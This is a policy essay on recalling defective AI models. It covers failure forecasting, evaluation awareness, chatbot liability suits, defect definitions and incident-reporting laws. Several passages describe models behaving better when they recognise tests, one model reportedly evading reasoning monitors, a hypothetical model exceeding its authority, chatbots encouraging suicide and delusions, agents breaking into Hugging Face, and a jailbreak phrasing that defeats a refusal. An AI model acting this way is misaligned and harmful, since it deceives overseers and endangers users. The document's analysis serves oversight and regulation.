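Testers may miss a rare flaw even when they know what to look for. Suppose a flaw appears once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a billion requests from the public would produce about 1,000 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day. They propose a way to use these small tests to predict failures at the larger scale.

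Their method relies on a model's ability to answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model almost always refuses may occasionally succeed. The request's "elicitation probability" is the fraction of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger tends to come from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of requests. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n requests, then −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n.

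In an example with invented numbers, the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will produce a harmful answer once in 10² tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A tester could therefore predict harmful answers without having seen one. To measure such small probabilities, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which didn't require sampling millions of answers.

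The researchers tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were, and the average error was much larger, at a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would produce such instructions more than half the time.

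A regulator could use forecasts like these to decide which models need closer examination. It would be harder to use them to justify an order that depended on whether a model would fail twice a year or 20 times. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample, and real use can go much further.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, only in greater numbers. But criminals change their requests when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Testers also have to name the behaviour they want to predict. OpenAI could have used the method to predict how often GPT-4o would flatter people, but only if the company had thought to measure flattery.

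Developers can make test requests more realistic by taking them from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on how the company's employees used its coding tool, Codex. This method should reveal problems with tasks that people already give to models, but it won't reveal much about tasks nobody has tried yet. Employees who write software are also a poor sample of the people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

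### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. This assumption becomes doubtful if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the real rate. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.02%, and the model will look five times safer even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

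Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without revealing it, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. Signs of awareness make a result such as GPT-6 Astra's 0% harder to interpret, because a model could produce it either by respecting its limits or by recognising the test, though they don't prove that a model behaves better because it is aware.

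Evaluation awareness weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, it can break into a computer network, whether or not it realized it was being tested. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures also still count. An authority could therefore accept a bad result as enough to establish a defect but refuse to accept a good result as proof that there isn't one. This suits a recall regime reasonably well, because the authority has to show that a product is defective, but it is more awkward for licensing, which depends on someone being able to show that a product is safe enough.

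Experience of use can fill part of the gap, since testers are trying to imitate real tasks, but someone has to notice the misbehaviour. Developers often look for it with automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests, so a clean record in public use could mislead for much the same reason as a clean test.

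### How much evidence to demand first

The argument from experience is often part of a broader demand that AI rules follow evidence of harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used this reasoning in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. So did several members of Congress, who wrote to him opposing the bill and said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that set the standard of evidence too high can make the evidence harder to get.

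Evidence from use is hard to obtain partly because companies hold much of it. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became hostile and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. OpenAI voluntarily published an account of the GPT-4o episode. Regulators who rely on experience of use to identify defects will learn very little if developers can keep failures private.

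Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is skewed towards harms that have happened before and are easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and they think this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39% of the time.

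The researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise hold a more moderate position than the politicians' letter might suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". It also called for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and proposed research into how much risk AI adds to what people can already do without it. Casper and colleagues object that the proposals are too vague for anyone to know when governments would have enough evidence, and that the article gives regulators no definite role in collecting it. They also complain that the article did not disclose five co-authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

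Added risk matters in defining a defect. One of the harmful sentences in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was a fact about household chemicals that anyone can find in safety advice. A model that repeats it breaks its developer's rules but hardly makes the public less safe. A test showing that a model gives forbidden answers is therefore not enough to show that those answers help people do harm.

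Both groups accept that governments need more evidence, and much of their disagreement is about whether the law should compel companies to produce it. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They recommend 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. Uncertainty is a good reason to adopt such rules early, because the rules reduce it. But Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, which would include ordering a model withdrawn or refusing to license one. Their argument is therefore strong against delaying the collection of evidence, but much less conclusive against people who object only that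 licensing is premature.

### Which defects need experience of use

A government doesn't need a record of public harm to define a defect that people can already describe and test for. Such defects include giving working instructions for a chemical weapon, or telling a user that a task is finished when it isn't. An authority could publish a list of these behaviours with a threshold for each, and failing a test would be enough to establish a defect. The first thresholds could be based on how earlier models performed. Experience of use would still help the authority revise the thresholds and learn which failures matter in practice.

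When a defect depends on how people react to a model, though, somebody has to observe the harm before anyone can write a good test for it. Testers could have measured flattery before April 2025, but they would have struggled to guess how many people would confide in a chatbot during a psychotic episode, or what months of such conversations would do to them. For these cases the law needs a general definition, such as the courts' "significant number of failures" in vehicle cases, which an authority can apply to problems that nobody had listed. Once the authority understands a problem well enough to test for it, it can add it to the list.

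A model may hide some kinds of misbehaviour during tests, such as deception or exceeding its authority. A regulator can define exactly what it forbids before the model is used, and can act on a failed test, but it will need evidence from real work before it puts much trust in a pass. Developers can collect some of this evidence by using the model internally or releasing it to a small group, provided they monitor it closely.

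The general definition works badly for a flaw that nobody has listed and that causes a catastrophe the first time it appears. Neither faster learning from use nor licensing would solve this, because the first failure is already the catastrophe and nobody has thought of a test for the flaw. The authority's best chance of preventing the catastrophe is to hear about smaller failures with the same cause before it happens.

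## Deciding whether a dangerous capability or a foreseeable misuse is a defect

An AI model can help someone do serious harm while working exactly as its developer intended. A model that is good at finding security flaws in software helps engineers repair those flaws and criminals exploit them. The judges in the vehicle cases never had this problem, because nobody wants a truck wheel that breaks. A recall authority for AI would have to decide whether the defect lies in the ability, in the safeguards that limit it, or in the decision to let people use it.

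Courts have dealt with similar questions for decades in product liability, the part of tort law that lets people sue over injuries from defective products. A recall authority would act under its own statute and wouldn't have to follow the courts' tests for a defect, but legislators would probably borrow from them. Lawyers are already arguing about how those tests apply to chatbots.

### How product law defines a defect

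American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a car with a bad weld does. It has a design defect if the design itself is too dangerous, even though the factory followed it. It has a warning defect if the maker failed to give reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable danger.

Most disputes about AI concern design, because everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same product. States differ in how they judge designs. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have chosen.

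*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reproduces California's jury instruction on risk and utility. The injured person must prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the cost and disadvantages of that design would have been. Many other states put the burden on the injured person, who must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts sometimes waive this requirement for very dangerous products with little social value, but a frontier model would hardly qualify.

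A maker must also account for reasonably foreseeable misuse when designing a product. Carmakers, for example, must allow for some careless owners. The rule is less settled when a third person uses the product to commit a crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to excuse the maker only if it couldn't have foreseen the crime. AI companies would struggle to argue this, since they have publicly warned about misuse. But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have protected gun makers from liability for entirely predictable crimes, partly because they thought liability would harm society. Different states could easily reach different answers about AI.

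### Can a product that works as built be defective?

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company that made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the relevant expectations were those of the people the bomb injured. A year earlier, in *McCarthy v. Olin Corporation*, another federal appeals court had rejected a claim by victims of a commuter train shooting against the maker of the bullets, which expand on impact. The court held that the bullets weren't defective, because they were designed to expand, and refused to weigh their risks against their benefits when nothing had gone wrong with the product.

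On this reasoning, skill at finding software flaws isn't a defect either, which seems right for any ability with substantial lawful uses. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software further. He thinks courts shouldn't hold a developer liable merely for releasing either model. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its model, but couldn't charge for all the model's benefits, would make the model less useful to everyone.

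Unlike a fertiliser company, which can't instruct its product to work for farmers but not for bombers, an AI developer can partly restrict its product to legitimate uses. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for customers it has checked. A model therefore comes with safeguards against misuse, and these can work badly even if its capabilities work perfectly.

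### What courts have decided about chatbots

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with a chatbot and took his own life. A federal trial court in Florida let her product-liability claims go ahead. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. The court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

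Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and inadequate warnings. It brings each claim under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test.

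Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it. The company points out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The terms seem a poor defence on foreseeability, because OpenAI evidently foresaw this use when it forbade it.

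In February 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* together with similar suits. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in these cases as a "software based service", and product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. California precedent gives OpenAI's position some support. Ramakrishnan notes that a state judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

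The Raines could still win on negligence if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The companies argued that federal law protected them from liability for what appeared on their platforms, but in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm regardless of its content. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

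Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. A man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after, his family alleges, ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Representatives of the two estates sued separately, and OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case brought for the son's estate as a duplicate. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm were not necessarily the same issue. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

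Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI. One complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" in the gunman's conversations, or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. OpenAI has answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company also argues a chatbot's maker isn't liable when criminals use factual information. OpenAI is defending the model's ability to supply facts, while the complaint alleges a different defect, the lack of a safeguard that would have recognised how the gunman meant to use them.

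These suits were still at an early stage in late November 2026, when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has rejected a comparison with psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

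*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

### Writing the answer into a statute

Legislators can settle some of these disputes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured people sue their developers under federal law. That would settle whether AI systems are products or services, but courts would still have to decide whether a particular ability or safeguard made a model unreasonably dangerous.

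The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test is broader than the American consumer expectations test because it doesn't limit the court to what the buyer expected.

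Courts applying the directive must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A criminal who tricks a model into helping with an attack doesn't fit that description well, so victims would probably do better to argue that the model lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. If they prove a defect, the criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability to them.

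Under the directive, courts must also take account of any recall or other safety intervention, whether by an authority or by the company. According to the preamble, though, such a step doesn't by itself create a presumption of defect. A legislature designing a recall regime for AI might copy this, since developers would be slower to withdraw a model voluntarily if doing so were treated as an admission that the model was defective. The directive governs only compensation and gives nobody the power to order a recall. It also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

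### Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, thinks negligence law fits frontier AI better than product liability does. A court judging whether a developer was careless can consider anything the developer did.

Product liability applies only to things that companies sell or distribute. It wouldn't cover a developer whose poor security let a thief steal a dangerous model, or one that gave a tester a private copy without vetting the tester's staff. Nor would it cover harm from agents a company uses internally, as with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. A company that publishes a model's weights to gain a commercial advantage may be liable under product law, but one without a commercial motive almost certainly isn't. Courts could extend the rules to fill these gaps. But product law holds everyone in the chain of distribution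 liable, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app might then have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that asking juries to compare designs would draw their attention away from some of the developer's mistakes. Developers arrive at most of a model's behaviour through automated trial and error in training, rather than designing it as an engineer designs a steering arm. If a system prompt tells the model to please its users, jurors can sensibly compare it with a different prompt. But if the developer tested too little, or its staff failed to notice that a customer was preparing an attack, asking for an alternative design obscures the mistake. Many cases will involve both design and conduct. For example, how much human checking is reasonable depends on how well the company's software flags suspicious conversations, and a jury in a negligence case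 can consider both together.

He also worries about product law's focus on consumers. Suppose a developer could prevent anyone from using an open-weight model to cause a pandemic, but only by making it less useful for legitimate biology. Users and the rest of the public would have different interests, and a developer already has financial reasons to favour its users.

A negligence claim requires the injured person to show what the company did wrong, but few outsiders understand frontier models well enough to testify about that. Some of the experts who could testify depend on the companies for access or hold shares in them from earlier jobs. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could, but wouldn't have to, find for them on that basis.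 He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation held by the model's users or by third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would qualify under either definition.

Negligence seems a less attractive test for recalls than for lawsuits. A careful developer can still release a dangerous model, and an authority should be able to have it repaired without accusing anyone of carelessness. Ramakrishnan's objection about coverage, however, applies fully to recalls. A recall statute that covered only models on sale would leave the authority powerless over one that a company used internally or gave to a few partners. His malfunction doctrine would also work well for recalls. An authority could open an investigation on the basis of one clear malfunction, require the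 developer to explain it, and decide later whether the cause justified an order.

### Ball's shield for misuse

Some people would exclude misuse from developers' liability almost entirely. Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, sets out such a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He compares AI to the telephone system, whose owners don't have to compensate people when a caller defrauds them.

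Under Ball's scheme, the government would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the standards. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including harm from a model that escaped during testing. Ball also suggests that the protection could end or weaken above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

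Such a rule would let developers know in advance what they had to do. Without it, they might fear that a jury would judge them in hindsight, and so make their models refuse reasonable questions about medicine or computer security. But the private bodies would compete for developers' business, and a lax one might attract more of it. The government could revoke a lax body's licence, but that would threaten only its future income. The bodies would have a stronger reason to be strict if they had to deposit money that they would lose after a serious failure.

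The telephone comparison is also weak. A telephone company adds nothing to a fraudster's skill and doesn't normally listen to calls, whereas a model may supply most of the skill, and the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use. If only the criminal were liable, many victims would get nothing, because criminals can rarely pay for the damage they do.

Ball's proposal is nevertheless compatible with recall. A legislature could shield a certified developer from damages for a customer's crime and still let an authority order the developer to repair the safeguard that the criminal got around. If victims lost the right to sue, someone else would need the power to demand the repair. The legislature would only have to define "defect" so that it covered a weak safeguard even when a customer had misused the model.

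### One case under each test

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The model explains how to repair a flaw but refuses to write code that exploits it. A tester discovers a phrasing that gets around the refusal in 60 of 100 attempts. Criminals find the same phrasing and use it to break into a hospital's computers.

The hospital could allege a manufacturing defect, since the developer intended the model to refuse and it didn't. But every customer received a model with the same flaw, so a court would more likely treat it as a design defect. A failure-to-warn claim would achieve little, because the criminal is the customer who would read the warning.

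The consumer-expectations test also works badly here, because the model finds flaws as a security engineer expects and a criminal hopes. Following the fertiliser case, a court could dismiss the claim without considering what the hospital expected. European law would let a court ask what safety the public was entitled to expect, and a refusal that fails more often than it works looks poor by that standard. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital couldn't.

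Under the risk-utility test, the result depends on which alternative design the hospital proposes. A model without the skill would be safer but would no longer help engineers repair software. A filter that detects the tester's method and similar tricks would keep most of that benefit, so proposing one would give the hospital a much stronger case.

In a negligence suit, the jury would ask how much testing the developer did and how quickly it responded to the tester. The developer might well escape liability if it fixed the problem within a day, but probably not if it ignored the report for two months.

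Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help most if the model had attacked the hospital by itself while carrying out an innocent task, since this would be a crime if a person did it. It is less clear how the doctrine would apply to a model that a criminal has deceived. His example is a user who obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to need them for defence. He argues that the model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, but that the developer could still be at fault for not monitoring such conversations.

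Under the known-hazard version of recall, the tester's report would be enough for the authority to open a case before anybody attacked a hospital.

### When the help was available anyway

The developer may answer that the criminals could have used another model. This argument is serious because repairing one model prevents no harm if everyone who wants its help can get the same help elsewhere. It can defeat a claim that the model caused the harm as well as a claim that its design was defective.

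To see how much depends on it, suppose that 1,000 criminals a year use the bypass, that 120 of them succeed in breaking into a network, and that each break-in costs $2 million. A better filter would block the bypass completely. It would cost $30 million a year, including the help that legitimate users would lose when it refused them by mistake. If the criminals simply switched to the next best thing, the filter would have these effects:

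| What the criminals could use instead | Break-ins after the repair | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Their own skills, without AI | 40 | $160 million |
| A weaker open-weight model | 70 | $100 million |
| A rival hosted model with the same weakness | 120 | None |

If the criminals' only alternative is the open-weight model, the filter is clearly worth its cost. If a rival hosted model has the same weakness, the criminals can switch to it and the filter prevents no harm, so the developer could say that its design isn't defective. But the rival could say the same, and the criminals would go on costing society $240 million a year. If an authority ordered both companies to install the filter, the criminals would have to use the open-weight model instead. The two filters would cost $60 million in total and prevent $100 million of harm.

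An authority should therefore leave out of the comparison any product that it could also order the maker to correct. Tort law has a precedent for refusing to excuse a whole industry in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few other tugs had them. But the comparison should still include published weights, which no order can take back, and foreign models that the authority can't reach. The developer should have to show that the alternative is as good, because a criminal may need expensive hardware and considerable skill to run an open-weight model as well as a company runs its own.

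Whether a repair is worth its cost can change quickly as open-weight models improve. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. If the open-weight model in the example improved until 100 of the 1,000 criminals succeeded with it, repairing both hosted models would prevent only $40 million of harm, less than the $60 million cost. An order would therefore need a review date.

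The case for letting defenders have a powerful model can also be stronger when criminals have better alternatives to it. Ramakrishnan cites the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which wrote in 2024 that security experts generally thought publishing security tools did more good than harm, partly because attackers often get hold of such tools anyway. He adds that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

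### Naming the defect

What the authority treats as the defect largely determines what it can order. If the defect is the capability itself, the developer has to retrain or withdraw the model, which takes the skill away from defenders as well as criminals. The authority would also have to decide how much skill is too much. Ramakrishnan compares three models: one that finds flaws only in simple code, one that finds them in sophisticated code, and one that can attack critical infrastructure by itself. He sees no natural boundary between these abilities, but thinks that as the risk of serious harm rises, developers need more caution and a better reason for release. A capability should probably count as a defect only if no available safeguard can reduce the expected harm below the benefits.

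A weak safeguard suits recall much better than a dangerous capability does, because the developer can often repair it without removing the capability, and the authority can repeat the test to check the repair. But skilled testers can usually find some way around any safeguard, so a rule that every bypass is a defect would make nearly every model defective. The authority would need to consider how much effort the bypass takes, how reliably it works, and how much dangerous help it gives beyond what people can get elsewhere. A bypass that anyone can copy from a website and that produces working attack code is a strong candidate for a defect, but one that takes an expert three weeks and produces a textbook explanation is not.

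Sometimes the model and its safeguards are as good as anyone could make them, and the developer's mistake is giving the wrong people access. A model that finds software vulnerabilities might be safe enough for 50 vetted security companies but too dangerous for the general public. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that lets an obviously careless customer use a model for which no effective safeguard exists. A design-defect claim would be hard to win in that case, because nobody could point to a better design.

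A recall statute that covered only defects in the product would have the same gap. Drafters could fill that gap by letting the authority restrict who may use a model, and for what, when existing access creates an unreasonable risk. The authority could use that power over a hosted model at any time, but over an open-weight model only before the weights are published.

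## Collecting reports and detecting a pattern of failures

However a statute defines a defect, the authority has to learn about failures before it can act on them. In *Wheels*, the government could compare the number of reported failures with the number of wheels GM had fitted. An AI authority would similarly need to know the number of failures and the number of uses, as well as which version of a model was running each time.

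Every quarter, American carmakers send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so investigators can notice when one car model has unusually many problems. The main AI laws instead require developers to report individual incidents, mostly very serious ones.

### What developers have to report

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same basic template, after California and New York. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and require them to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's statute, lists four kinds:

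- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

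A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

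The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) offers them a way to comply and sets deadlines by type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

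| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | As in California |
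| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Usually, though a serious security breach is enough |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

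The European code covers far more of the harm that people already attribute to chatbots than the state laws do. A developer would have ten days to report the suicide of a user in Europe if it had good reason to suspect that its chatbot had contributed, even indirectly. The state laws probably wouldn't require a report, because one suicide is not a catastrophe as they define it, and a chatbot that encourages suicide hasn't obviously escaped its developer's control. OpenAI would therefore not have to report most of the deaths behind the lawsuits against it to the new state offices.

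The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't appear to have injured anyone, so a state would receive a report of a similar event only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. But the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code.

The laws also differ in how much information they require. California's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The statute doesn't expressly require the model version or how often similar incidents had occurred, and an authority would need both to detect a pattern. New York could add such requirements more easily, because its new office can write rules as needed. California's agency lacks such broad power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's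 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

European developers who follow the code must identify the model, describe the chain of events and eventually analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They must also report related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. These requirements apply only to reports on serious incidents, so a developer that has not had one can keep its near misses to itself. The initial report can leave out the root cause. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then has 60 days to send a final report. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission published a form for these reports in November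 2025.

The New York law places no duty on the large group of companies that only build on or host someone else's model. As Davis Wright Tremaine explain, these companies aren't frontier developers. If a start-up turns a frontier model into a therapy app, it is the first to hear from distressed patients, but only the model's developer has to report. The European code deals with this partly by having developers tell app makers and users how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities.

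Outsiders will see little of what the states collect. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests and promise yearly summaries, which start in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will anonymise and combine the reports, so a hospital choosing between two models could not tell from them which had caused more incidents. Companies are more candid when their reports stay confidential, and some reports would show criminals how to repeat an attack. But an authority could keep the details secret and still publish the number of confirmed failures for each model.

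### Reports from the public

The public can also report incidents in all three states. The statutes require the state offices to review developers' reports, but provide only that they "may" review those from everyone else. NHTSA, by contrast, treats drivers' complaints as one of its main ways of finding defects. AI users are less able than drivers to recognise a failure, but they discovered GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI acted on it.

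Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses a machine-learning model to search the news. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that the monitor relies mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, also draws heavily on published accounts.

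Press reports are a good way for an authority to learn of a new kind of failure, but a poor way to measure how common it is. Journalists cover a shooting or a suicide, but not the hundredth person to lose $400 to a fraudster who used a chatbot. The number of stories can also rise because more people use AI or because more reporters write about it.

When drug regulators don't know how many people took a drug, they can compare the mix of complaints about it with the mix for other drugs. Suppose an authority has 1,000 complaints about one AI model, 40 of them about dangerous medical advice, and 9,000 about other models, 90 of them about such advice. Dangerous medical advice makes up 4% of complaints about the first model and 1% of complaints about the others. This fourfold difference gives the authority a reason to ask the developer for data, but it doesn't prove a defect. The first model may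 attract more patients, or a well-known lawsuit may have prompted its users to complain.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They suggest starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening the criteria as officials learn, because in other reporting systems trivial reports have made useful ones hard to find. Reading reports is expensive, and they cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years running its compulsory scheme for cyber incidents, though they expect the benefits to be much larger.

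Starting with a narrow reporting duty makes sense for a system meant to warn the government of emergencies, but it suits a recall regime less well, because the authority has to infer defects from accumulated failures. If developers report only deaths, thefts and catastrophes, the authority may receive a few reports a year about unrelated problems. The regime could require urgent reports for a short list of incidents and simple counts for a much wider range of failures.

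Making reporting compulsory also doesn't guarantee that people will report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and others comply poorly with mandatory rules on reporting adverse reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works best when the reporter also wants the problem solved, or when the law offers some protection in return. The European code takes a small step in this direction by having signatories recognise in its preamble (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

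### What developers can see for themselves

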